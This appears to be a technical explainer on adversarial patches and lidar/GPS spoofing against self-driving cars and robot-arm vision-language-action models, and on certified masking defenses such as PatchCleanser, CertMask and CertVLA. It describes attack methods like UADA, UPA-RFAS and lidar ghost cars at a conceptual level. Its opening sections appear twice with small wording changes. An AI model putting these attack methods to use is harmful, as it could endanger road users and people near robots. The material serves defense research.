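# Defenses against physical patches and sensor spoofing in robots and self-driving vehicles

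## How patches and false signals reach a controller, and how defenses are judged

Self-driving cars, drones and robot arms run on software, called an embodied controller, that turns sensor readings into movements. Because these readings come from the open world, an attacker can influence the machine without access to its computer. One way is an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that covers part of the scene and has been optimized to cause errors in a vision model. The other is sensor spoofing, which means sending false physical signals, such as laser pulses or radio waves, so that a sensor reports something untrue. Researchers have studied both for about a decade. Some defenses authenticate the signal at the sensor, some clean the camera image or compare it with other sensors' readings, and others retrain the model that chooses the movements.

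### One turn of the control loop

Most cars, ground robots and drones process sensor data in much the same order. Cameras, radar, satellite receivers and lidar (which measures distance by timing laser pulses) supply the readings. A perception module detects objects in these readings, and a localization module estimates the vehicle's position. In a car, a tracker then links detections across frames into paths, and a prediction module extends those paths into the near future. A planner picks the maneuver, and a controller turns it into steering and braking. The sensors then take new readings from the vehicle's new position, and the cycle repeats. The lowest-level controllers in a drone can run 400 times a second.

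A patch enters this chain in the scene, in front of the lens. The camera records it accurately, and the first wrong value appears inside the vision model. A spoofed signal causes an error earlier, at the sensor. A lidar that picks up an attacker's pulses passes on a false measurement, which can lead to the wrong maneuver even if every later module works as designed. A lidar that authenticates its own pulses therefore gives no protection against a sticker on a stop sign, nor can a vision model hardened against stickers correct a forged satellite position.

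One wrong frame often does no harm, because trackers tolerate missed detections, but this protection is much weaker against attacks aimed at the tracker itself. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) measured this for cars. With a tracker set to a 60-frame threshold (two seconds of video), an attacker who only hides an object from the detector must succeed in more than 98% of frames to be sure of defeating the tracker, and no patch at the time came close. An attacker who instead briefly shifts the object's detected position, so that the tracker follows a false path, needed only two or three consecutive frames on average.

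Sustained errors are worse because of the loop. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write the cycle for a robot arm as

$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the camera image at step $t$, $l$ the written instruction, $a_t$ the action, $s_t$ the state of the arm and its surroundings, and $\mathcal{T}$ the physics that leads from one state to the next. A patch $p$ in view changes the action to $f(x_t \oplus p, l)$, with $\oplus$ standing for the patch laid over the image. The changed action leads to a different state, and the next image comes from that state. If the patch then disappears, the arm is slightly off course and can usually correct itself. If it stays, each action starts from the error left by the last one, until the arm reaches positions that none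 of its training examples contained. At that point even a clean image may not help much. Wang and colleagues saw both outcomes. In short, tightly constrained tasks the arm often corrected small deviations before the end, while in long ones the deviations piled up and the time ran out.

A test that lets this happen, with each action changing what the sensors pick up next, is a closed-loop test.

### When a sensor error becomes a driving failure

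A detector can miss a parked car without causing a crash. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defenses and drew a graph for each attack. The graph connects the attack to the internal errors it produces and to the physical outcome, and each arrow gives the condition that must hold for the error to spread. They also rated the errors by how precisely the attacker controls them, how strong they are, how many frames in a row they last, and how close to the vehicle they appear. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity.

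The worked example is a ghost car, which an attacker creates by sending false pulses to a lidar. In the direct attack, the ghost appears just ahead of the victim's car, which brakes hard. Spoofing anything within five meters of a modern lidar remains difficult, however, because nearby objects return dense, detailed points that are hard to fake. The indirect attack is more practical. The attacker places a moving ghost at medium range and keeps it there over many frames. The tracker gives it a path, the prediction module extends that path into the victim's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. The later modules would filter out the error if it lasted a single frame, but they amplify it because it persists.

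Other sensors can also make an attack harder. An object that vanishes from the lidar data may still be visible in the camera image. Yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors. I think this means that many published attacks may be weaker on a real car than in the published tests, and that there is little evidence for how well combining sensors protects against attacks.

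## How patches and false signals reach a controller, and how defenses are judged

Self-driving cars, drones and robot arms run on software, called an embodied controller, that turns sensor readings into movements. Because these readings come from the open world, an attacker can influence the machine without access to its computer. One way is an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that covers part of the scene and is optimized to make a vision model err. The other is sensor spoofing, sending false physical signals, such as laser pulses or radio waves, so that a sensor reports something untrue. Researchers have studied both for about a decade. Some defenses authenticate the signal at the sensor, some clean the camera image or compare it with other sensors' readings, and others retrain the model that chooses the movements.

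### One turn of the control loop

Most cars, ground robots and drones process sensor data in similar steps. Cameras, radar, satellite receivers and lidar (which measures distance by timing laser pulses) supply the data. A perception module finds objects in it, while a localization module estimates where the vehicle is. In a car, a tracker then joins detections from successive frames into paths, and a prediction module extends those paths into the near future. A planner picks the maneuver, and a controller turns it into steering and braking. The vehicle moves, and the cycle repeats with readings from its new position. The lowest-level controllers in a drone can run 400 times a second.

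A patch is part of the scene in front of the camera. The camera records it accurately, and the first wrong value appears inside the vision model. A spoofed signal causes an error earlier, at the sensor. For example, a lidar that picks up an attacker's pulses passes on a false measurement, which can lead to the wrong maneuver even if every later module works as designed. Authenticating lidar pulses therefore gives no protection against a sticker on a stop sign, and a vision model hardened against stickers cannot correct a forged satellite position.

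One wrong frame often does no harm, because trackers tolerate missed detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) quantified this for cars. With a tracker set to a 60-frame threshold (two seconds of video), an attacker who only hides an object from the detector must succeed in more than 98% of frames to be sure of the result, and no patch at the time came close to that rate. The same study also tested an attack on the tracker itself, which briefly shifts an object's detected position so that the tracker follows a false path. This attack needed only two or three consecutive frames on average.

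Sustained errors are worse because of the loop. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write the cycle for a robot arm as

$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the camera image at step $t$, $l$ the written instruction, $a_t$ the action, $s_t$ the state of the arm and its surroundings, and $\mathcal{T}$ the physics that leads from one state to the next. A patch $p$ in view changes the action to $f(x_t \oplus p, l)$, with $\oplus$ standing for the patch laid over the image. The changed action leads to a different state, and the next image comes from that state. If the patch then disappears, the arm is slightly off course and can usually correct itself. If it stays, each action starts from the error left by the last one, until the arm reaches positions that none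 of its training examples contained. At that point even a clean image may not help much. The team saw both outcomes. In short, tightly constrained tasks the arm could correct small deviations before the end, while in long ones the deviations piled up and the time often ran out.

A test that lets this happen, with each action changing what the sensors pick up next, is a closed-loop test.

### When a sensor error becomes a driving failure

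A detector can miss a parked car without causing a crash. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (security researchers' shorthand for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defenses to trace how such errors spread. For each attack, they drew a graph linking the attack to the internal errors it produces and the physical outcome, and labeled each arrow with the condition under which the error spreads. They also rated the errors by how precisely the attacker controls them, how strong they are, how many consecutive frames they last, and how close to the vehicle they appear. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for continuity.

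Their example is a ghost car, which an attacker creates by sending false pulses to a lidar. On the direct route, the victim's software detects an obstacle just ahead and brakes hard. This requires a ghost at very close range, but spoofing anything within five meters of a modern lidar remains difficult because real objects there return dense, detailed points. The indirect route is more practical. The attacker places a moving ghost at medium range and keeps it there over many frames. Later modules would filter out a single bad frame, but they amplify this persistent error. The tracker assigns the ghost a path, the prediction module extends that path into the victim's way, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

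Other sensors can also make an attack harder. An object that vanishes from the lidar data may still be visible in the camera image. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only four against a system that combines sensors. Many published attacks may therefore be less effective on a real car than they were in tests, but there is also little evidence on how well combining sensors protects a car.

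Ordinary engineering choices also affect how much damage an attack can do. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses its neural prediction model only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise lane information dominates the forecast, and an attack on the neural model has little effect. Errors in indirect inputs, such as a misread traffic sign, do damage only in certain scenes. Localization errors are an exception because so many modules depend on the vehicle's estimated position. In a simulated test on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues shifted that position by less than a meter, and the prediction module forecast that another car would accelerate toward the vehicle.

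Experts drew these graphs by hand, using their own judgment. Fifteen specialists checked a sample and mostly found the graphs faithful, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The graphs also leave out vehicles and robots in which one large neural network handles everything from sensing to control, and much of the recent work on patches concerns those systems.

### Vision-language-action models and the LIBERO benchmark

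A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot actions. It has no separate tracker or planner to catch a mistake. In OpenVLA, an open model that many attack studies use, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts these into the language model's input format. The language model combines them with the instruction, and an action head produces the movement. Each action has seven values: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. The original OpenVLA picks each of the six movement values from 256 evenly spaced steps.

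Many VLAs predict a run of actions from one image, which is called action chunking. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the number of actions the model predicts from the number the robot carries out before it uses a new image. Using new images more often makes the robot more responsive but takes more computation. Between updates, the robot acts on an old image, which *VLA-Corrector* (2026) calls an "open-loop blind spot". This weakens the reassuring rule about single frames, because one bad frame can make the whole run of actions wrong if the model plans from it.

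Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced the four suites now in common use, with ten tasks in each. The Spatial suite varies where objects are, Object varies what the arm must pick up, and Goal varies the task while keeping the scene fixed. Tasks in the Long suite combine several stages. Attack studies generally count an episode as a failure if the arm has not finished the task within a set number of time steps, for instance 220 for Spatial and 520 for Long.

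Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *LIBERO-RIG* that the best open models now succeed in 93% to 98% of ordinary LIBERO episodes. But success dropped without any attacker when the team changed only the hardware setup, such as the camera mounting or calibration. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at a medium level of disturbance and 50.9% at the highest. Moving the main camera reduced success the most.

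One of their control experiments compares false position reports with real motion errors. When they added noise to the arm position that the models received as input, success rates hardly changed, apparently because the models locate the arm from camera images. When they added the same kind of noise to the low-level controller's own position estimate, which made the arm move incorrectly, one model's success rate fell from 96% to 47% at an error of two centimeters. The camera is therefore the most important input for an attacker targeting this kind of VLA.

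### Two patch attacks that later studies use as tests

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024), by Wang, Han and colleagues, a different team from the Wang and Han of 2026, introduced the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA). Neighboring steps among the 256 differ so little that making the model choose a wrong one may barely change the arm's movement, so UADA optimizes the patch to push the action toward the far end of its range. The attacker needs a copy of a model to compute this.

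Without a patch, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of LIBERO episodes. A patch of random noise raised this to 28.3%, so a strange object in view does some harm by itself. The strongest UADA patch raised it to 100%, including on models trained differently from the one used to make the patch. On a real arm the attack succeeded in just over 43% of trials, but that is not an upper limit for physical attacks. The 2026 team later printed an 18-centimeter patch and ran two tasks 50 times each with and without it. The robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other.

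*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents UPA-RFAS, an attack that needs no access to the victim's model. The attacker optimizes one patch on a freely available stand-in, in this case OpenVLA. The patch can also work on other VLAs because they represent images in partly similar ways. It disturbs those shared representations, draws the model's attention to itself and weakens the link between image and instruction. The patch covers about 5% of the picture. The table gives average success in LIBERO.

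| Victim model | No patch | Patch made from simulated images | Patch made from real-world images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model per suite | 97.00% | 43.50% | 61.50% |
| π0, a VLA with a different design | 92.00% | 86.00% | 83.50% |

The first two victim models are descendants of the stand-in. Against π0, which is not, the patch made from simulated images caused 24 extra failures in 400 episodes. On this evidence, the attack transfers very well within a family of models but only modestly outside it. The tests in the last column, which the paper labels "physical", also ran in simulation. Lu and colleagues did test the patch on a real arm, and it made the arm fail every attempt, but they ran only a handful. They suggest that motion smoothing and mechanical slack let real robots absorb some wrong decisions.

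### Four questions for any defense

A defense's threat model states the limits on what an attacker can change and what the attacker knows. It might assume a single patch below a certain size, or a spoofer without the secret key. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within the threat model can change a stated property of the output. Masking defenses, for example, can guarantee that no patch below a given size changes the label of a particular traffic sign image. The guarantee does not cover larger patches, and a correct label does not by itself stop the car. An empirical defense is supported only by tests against particular attacks.

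Judging a defense requires knowing what its tests measured. For the reasons above, a detector's accuracy on single images is weak evidence that a robot will finish its task in a closed loop. Failure rates under attack are informative only when compared with the rate without an attack. A 28% failure rate under a patch, for example, is only 4.5 percentage points higher than the same robot's 23.5% failure rate without it.

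An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to get past it. This is usually the hardest test for an empirical defense, and the tracker study shows how much can change when the attacker targets the protective component. Some defenses fail even against attacks that aren't adaptive. The 2026 team tried two simple ways of removing fine patterns from its patched images, and the attack's average success rate fell only from 81.0% to 79.2% with JPEG compression and 80.2% with a blur.

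Defenses are also judged by nominal performance, which is how well the system does its task with the defense switched on and no attack under way. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), retraining OpenVLA's vision encoder on attacked images reduced failures under attack but raised failures without an attack by 1.6%. For detectors, the main drawback is the false alarm rate, the share of unattacked cases in which they report an attack. At 30 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags just 1% of frames raises an alarm about every three seconds, and a car that brakes each time is dangerous even when nobody is attacking it.

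## Masking with a guarantee for traffic signs

Software can stop a sticker from misleading a vision model by blanking out the part of the image that contains it, and an ordinary classifier can then classify what remains. But nobody knows in advance where the sticker is, and covering every possible place in turn yields many answers, some of which the attacker still controls. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives a method for picking the right answer and a proof that it works on certain images.

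PatchCleanser works with any image classifier. It is designed to defend against an adaptive attacker who can place one square patch, with any content, anywhere in the image. The defender needs an upper estimate of the patch's size. PatchCleanser always returns a label, whereas an earlier masking defense, Minority Reports, only raised an alarm when predictions for the masked images differed. An attacker can keep such an alarm on permanently, leaving a driverless car with no reading of the sign.

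### Two rounds of masks

The defense uses a fixed set of square masks, arranged in a grid and overlapping enough that any patch up to the assumed size fits entirely inside at least one of them. In the first round, it applies each mask to a separate copy of the image, and the classifier labels every copy. If the image is clean, the copies usually all get the same label, because a stop sign with a corner covered still looks like a stop sign. The defense then returns that label. If the image contains a patch, at least one mask covers it completely, and that copy usually gets the true label. Copies that still show the patch may get the attacker's label.

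A majority vote would not settle the disagreement, because most copies still show the patch. Suppose the classifier labels 31 of 36 copies "speed limit 80", four "stop" and one "yield". The defense takes each of the five minority copies in turn and tries every mask in the set as a second mask. If the first mask hid the patch, the second masks fall on a clean image and the label stays "stop" every time. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will cover it, and the label should change. The defense returns the first minority label that stays the same under every second mask, or the majority label if none does.

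The proof needs one condition on the clean image. Write $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its true label and $x \odot m$ for the image under mask $m$. The condition is

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1.$$

The two masks may be the same, so the condition includes single masks. Suppose an attacker adds any patch within the threat model, and let $m^*$ be a mask that hides it. Applying $m^*$ removes all of the attacker's pixels, so the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean image with the same mask.

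Under that condition the defense cannot return a wrong label:

- If all first-round copies agree, they agree on $y$, because the copy under $m^*$ has the label $y$.
- If a minority label survives every second mask, it also survives $m^*$, and under $m^*$ the label is $y$.
- If the majority label is wrong, the copy under $m^*$ belongs to the minority. All its second-round labels are $y$, so the defense returns $y$ before it ever falls back on the majority.

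### Mask size and computing cost

How large the masks must be follows from a short argument along one side of the image. Let each mask be $m$ pixels wide and start $s$ pixels after the previous one, a distance called the stride. The first mask covers pixels $0$ to $m-1$. A patch $p$ pixels wide that sticks out beyond this mask must start at pixel $m-p+1$ or later. The next mask starts at pixel $s$, so the patch cannot begin in front of it as long as $s \le m-p+1$. Rearranged, this gives the covering condition:

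$$p \le m - s + 1.$$

If the second mask doesn't fully cover the patch either, the same argument applies to the third, and so on to the edge of the image. For a square image, the condition must hold both horizontally and vertically.

A designer usually fixes the number of masks per side, $k$, and calculates the stride and mask width from it. For an image $n$ pixels wide and a patch $p$ pixels wide, the stride $s$ is $(n-p+1)/k$, rounded up, and the mask width is $p+s-1$. With a 32-pixel image, a 5-pixel patch and six masks per side, the stride is $28/6$, rounded up to 5, and the masks are 9 pixels wide.

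Six masks per side make 36 in all. To certify an image, an engineer runs the classifier on the 36 copies with one mask and the $36 \times 35 / 2 = 630$ copies with two different masks. All 666 predicted labels must be right. Engineers do this check in the laboratory, on test images whose true labels are known. The share of images that pass is the certified accuracy, a lower bound on the defense's accuracy on that test set against any attack within the threat model. It does not guarantee that the car will read a particular sign on the road correctly, because the car has no true label to check against.

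Ordinary use takes less computation. When all the first-round predictions agree, the defense stops after 36 passes. Each masked copy with a minority prediction adds at most 35 more, and software that stores its results never needs more than 666 in total. Still, PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. In that time, a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels about nine meters, and a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 20 new images. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest defending only some of the frames or spreading the passes over several cards.

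Those figures come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a patch covering 2% of the image. On images without a patch, accuracy was 83.9% with the defense, compared with 84.8% for the same type of network without it.

### Why traffic signs are harder

A dog in a photograph is usually still recognizable after masking because many of its parts identify it. Traffic signs often differ only in a small symbol at the center, which a mask can cover. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the guarantee in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They used a German benchmark with 43 classes of sign and a patch covering 2.4% of the image. If the image shows an area 75 centimeters wide, the patch is equivalent to a sticker about 12 centimeters wide.

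With normally trained networks, unmodified PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of images for a small network and 4.8% for ResNet-50, a larger standard one. The team traced the small network's failure to masks in the middle of the grid. A single mask at the border caused an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four central masks caused one of 50% to 59%. An image loses its certificate if even one of its 666 masked versions is mislabeled. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test passed, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits.

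Their remedy, mask-aware training, changes only the classifier. It covers each training image with a random pair of the defense's masks, so the network has to learn from what remains visible. Half the time, one of the two masks comes from the central 4 × 4 block of the grid, and otherwise it can come from anywhere. The masks, voting rule and certification stay the same, so the proof still applies. The table gives the results as percentages of images.

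| Network and training | Clean, no defense | Clean, with defense | Certified | Patched, no defense | Patched, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

Retraining raised certified accuracy by more than 50 points for both networks. With the defense on, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points for the small network and 2.4 for ResNet-50. A manufacturer would give up more than that, because compared with normally trained networks without the defense, the losses are 4.7 and 5.5 points. The defended ResNet-50 misclassifies about one clean sign in 16, up from one in 125.

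A defense with a valid proof can still do more harm than good when hardly any images meet the proof's condition. With normal training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy on patched images because the network misclassified so many of the masked copies.

Saxena and colleagues optimized their patches against the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attacker could lower the 85.7%, and only the certified 60.0% is guaranteed to hold. The team used 2,000 of the benchmark's 12,630 test images, trained each network once, and inserted all patches digitally. Printed stickers under real lighting are still untested, although the proof depends only on the patch's size and shape, not its appearance.

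Training also can't help when two masks together hide everything that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, because no classifier can then reliably tell the signs apart. The study doesn't report how many speed-limit signs were certified after retraining, a number that would matter a great deal to a carmaker.

### Attempts to make masking cheaper

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network again for every mask. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) runs the slow part once and masks the intermediate results. This would fail in an ordinary network because information from the patch spreads to every intermediate value, or feature. PatchCURE therefore restricts the early layers so that each feature depends on only a small region of the image.

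If each feature depends on a region $r$ pixels wide and neighboring regions start $s$ pixels apart, a patch of width $p$ can corrupt at most $(p+r-1)/s$ features in a row, rounded up. One version of PatchCURE cuts a 224-pixel image into 14 vertical strips, each 16 pixels wide, so a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most three strips. Double masking over the strip features removes the corrupted ones, and only the layers after those features have to run many times.

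The designer can choose where to split the network. A late split makes the defense nearly as fast as an undefended model, and versions with a late split certified at least 18 percentage points more of the ImageNet images than earlier defenses of similar speed. But narrow views give the network less context, which lowers its accuracy. An early split recovers that accuracy but takes more time, and a split before the first layer is the same as PatchCleanser.

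*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops the second round of masks and places the masks so densely that at least $k$ of them hide any patch completely. A mask of width $M$ hides a patch of width $p$ when the patch's center falls in a central zone $M-p$ wide. Tiling the image with these zones covers every patch position once, and adding shifted copies of the grid raises the coverage to $k$. The classifier labels each masked copy of the image once. If the labels disagree and one of them occurs exactly $k$ times, the defense returns that label, on the assumption that it came from the $k$ copies in which the patch is hidden. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

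The number of passes CertMask needs then grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. CertMask can still need more passes than PatchCleanser. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, Lyu and colleagues used 48-pixel masks and sixfold coverage, for which their formula gives $42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$ masks. PatchCleanser's standard setting needs 36 passes on an easy image and 666 at worst. CertMask needs fewer passes only when both methods use masks of the same size. With 48-pixel masks, PatchCleanser would need 144 masks and 10,440 passes to certify an image.

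CertMask reports 75.5% certified accuracy against a 2% patch on ImageNet, up from PatchCleanser's 62.1%, with slightly better clean accuracy. Part of the reason must be that CertMask classifies the image with only one 48-pixel mask on it at a time, while PatchCleanser's standard setting uses two 64-pixel masks.

However, CertMask's certified figure has weaker support than PatchCleanser's. CertMask's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch position, but not that the vote then picks the right label. Suppose six masked copies are labeled "stop" because the mask hides the patch, and two more because a half-covered patch no longer works. "Stop" now occurs eight times instead of exactly six, so the rule falls back on the majority, and the attacker's label wins. An attacker could also try to make a wrong label occur exactly six times. PatchCleanser's second round is designed to rule out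 such cases, and CertMask has no proven substitute for it.

### Several objects in one picture

Street scenes usually contain more than one object. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends certificates to classifiers that list everything in an image. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question (is there a stop sign, is there a cyclist) and applies a single-label defense such as PatchCleanser to each. One run of the network on a masked copy produces a result for every class, so the extra classes add little computing time.

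Certifying each class separately overstates the damage one patch can do, because the patch can be in only one place. For example, a picture might contain a stop sign, a cyclist and a pedestrian, none of which passes certification by itself. If a patch can erase the sign or the cyclist only from the lower left, and the pedestrian only from near the top, no single patch can erase all three. PatchDEMUX records the vulnerable positions for each class and counts the losses at the worst position.

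Jacob and colleagues tested this on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Without an attack, the defense lowered average precision from 91.1% to 85.3%. Certified average precision was 41.8% with separate certificates and 44.9% with the positions taken into account. Many objects in these scenes are small, and a mask large enough to hide the patch often hides the object too.

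A car needs to know where objects are as well as which ones are present. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a certified defense for detectors, which draw a box around each object. It addresses patches that make an object disappear. The defense draws $k$ evenly spaced vertical lines and $k$ horizontal ones across the image, blanks out each side of every line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on all $4k$ results plus the original. Any patch of reasonable size lies wholly on one side of some line, so the defender does not need to know its size or shape.

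The same pedestrian may turn up in many of these images, so the defense merges overlapping boxes. An attacker could exploit that step by creating a false box that absorbs the correct one. The certificate therefore requires any box that could replace a correct one to cover a stated share of the object. Performance without an attack fell by about 1%, and the share of objects certified was roughly 10 to 40 percentage points higher than with DetectorGuard, the only earlier certified defense of this kind.

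The certificate guarantees only a box with the right label over at least part of the object. A box around a pedestrian's legs can qualify. The guarantee also doesn't cover false detections, so a patch may still add a phantom pedestrian and make the car brake unnecessarily.

The extra detector runs take time from the car's other tasks. *ARES* (2025) describes a scheduler that uses a fast, unprotected detector by default and switches to a certified one only after it detects an attack. This raised the frame rate by up to 8.9 times over the baseline. In tests with randomly generated sets of tasks, it also improved schedulability, the ability to meet every deadline, by 40.8% to 62.9%.

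However, the guarantee now depends on the attack detector switching the car into its protected mode. If a patch hides a pedestrian without triggering it, the car stays in its unprotected mode, where no certificate applies. An attacker could also trigger the attack detector on purpose to slow the system down, which the certified detector's proof doesn't cover either.

### Limits of the guarantee on the road

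Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues point out in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of 17 certified defenses, that a patch can grow in the image as the car approaches. Halving the distance doubles the patch's width and quadruples its area, so a patch that filled 2% of the frame now fills 8%, more than masks sized for 2% can cover. Even with masks sized for each patch, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62.1% for a 32-pixel patch to 46.1% for 64 pixels and 20.5% for 112 pixels.

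A designer can size the masks for the largest patch expected. This reduces clean accuracy only slightly, keeping it above 80% even for the 112-pixel patch, but far fewer images can be certified. Giving the classifier a close crop of each sign avoids much of the problem, since the crop scales sign and sticker together, but the classifier then relies on a detector to find the sign and crop it correctly.

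Certified accuracy also depends on which patch shapes the defense must cover. Using masks of six different shapes, PatchCleanser can cover every rectangular patch that takes up 1% of the image, from squares to long thin strips. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, its certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles and 68.2% against squares alone.

An attacker can also use several stickers, which are harder still to defend against. To handle two patches, the defense has to use pairs of masks instead of single masks, and certification has to check every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, this raises the number of passes from 666 to 66,711. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of the same total area.

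Another question is whether a car could issue a certificate while driving, when the image may already contain a patch. The obvious check uses the classifier's label for the unmasked image in place of the unknown true label, and tests whether every pair of masks gives that same label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that, for images whose clean version is certified, this check fails whenever the patch has fooled the classifier, because some mask hides the patch and restores the true label, which contradicts the unmasked image's label. PatchCleanser still returns the right answer in such a case, but the car cannot know that the answer is guaranteed.

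MRCert solves this by checking combinations of up to four masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet images attacked with 16-pixel patches, MRCert returned the right label with a valid certificate for 35.1% of the images that fooled the classifier, while PatchCURE did so for none. On clean images, MRCert certified 57.8% and PatchCURE 63.5%. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took MRCert 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car.

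A certified label also doesn't guarantee a safe drive. In every defense above, the proof covers only the output of a single vision model, and Xiang and colleagues found no certificate for a complete driving system. A sign that fails because a mask hides its digits will probably fail in frame after frame, so certifying 60% of traffic signs doesn't give a car an independent 60% chance in each frame. A memory of earlier detections helps little if those were wrong too. For robot arms, where the output is a movement and not a label, CertVLA applies masking to the actions themselves. For cars, the survey leaves open whether certifying the whole system would be easier, because one module could back up another, or harder, because more can go wrong.

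## CertVLA: a guarantee for robot-arm actions

Masking defenses for traffic signs compare labels, which either match or don't, but a vision-language-action model outputs numbers. OpenVLA-OFT produces eight actions per call with seven values each, so two masked copies of an image give two lists of 56 numbers. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends double masking to such outputs. Its tests include the UPA-RFAS patch, an attack from another study with Hui Lu as first author.

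### From labels to movements

Covering one corner of a robot's camera image may change a movement from 0.42 to 0.43. A defense that required these values to match exactly would reject almost every action, even without an attack.

Some models output different actions when given the same image twice. π0 and its successor π0.5, for example, generate a sequence of actions by refining random noise, a method called flow matching. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of repeated calls on the same frame. For π0.5, individual values differed by up to 0.1, on a scale where switching the gripper from open to closed is a change of 2. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, they differed by up to 1.96.

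The defense therefore needs a tolerance loose enough for harmless variation to pass the test but tight enough that an attacker can't steer the arm within it. In a closed loop, a guarantee for one action also doesn't cover the whole episode.

### Measuring the difference between two actions

CertVLA measures how far a run of actions $A$ lies from another run $B$ with

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{|a_v-b_v|}{w_v}.$$

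$V$ is the number of values in the actions that the robot carries out before it calls the model again (56 for OpenVLA-OFT). The settings of value $v$ in the two runs are $a_v$ and $b_v$, and $w_v$ is the largest possible change from $b_v$. Suppose a value can range from −1 to 1 and $B$ sets it to 0.5. The largest possible change is 1.5, down to −1, so if the other run sets the value to 0.2, the change counts as $0.3/1.5 = 0.2$. The distance is 0 for identical runs and can't exceed 1.

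Because $d$ is an average, it can change only slightly even when the task fails. If a patch flips the gripper command in one of OpenVLA-OFT's eight actions, $d$ grows by only 1/56, or about 0.018. Flipping it in all eight adds 1/7, or about 0.14. If the arm drops the cup as a result, it has failed, even if the other six values in each action match. Whether such a flip passes depends on the tolerance.

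In CertVLA, $B$ always comes from an image with one mask and is called the anchor. $A$ comes from the same image with a second mask added. How much the two normally differ depends on where the masks are, since hiding an empty corner of the table matters less than hiding the gripper. Lu and colleagues therefore run episodes without an attack, record the distance for every ordered pair of masks, and take the 95th percentile as that pair's normal variation, $Q_{i,j}$. The defense then works with the normalized distance

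$$z_{i,j} = \frac{d(A_{i,j}, A_i)}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon},$$

where $A_i$ is the anchor under mask $i$, $A_{i,j}$ the action under masks $i$ and $j$, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means that the second mask changed the action about as much as it does in the most variable 5% of clean cases.

### One decision with three masks

For each query, or call for new actions, the defense applies a first mask, computes the anchor, and then adds every second mask in turn. As soon as one normalized distance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, it drops the anchor and tries the next first mask. It accepts the first anchor that stays within $\tau$ under every second mask. The robot carries out this anchor, which was computed using an image with only one mask.

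Suppose three masks cover the left, middle and right of the image, and only the right mask completely covers a patch on the right. The threshold is 1.5, and the numbers in this table are invented. The table leaves out pairs that use the same mask twice, because their distance is zero.

| First mask | Second mask | Normal variation | Measured distance | Normalized distance |
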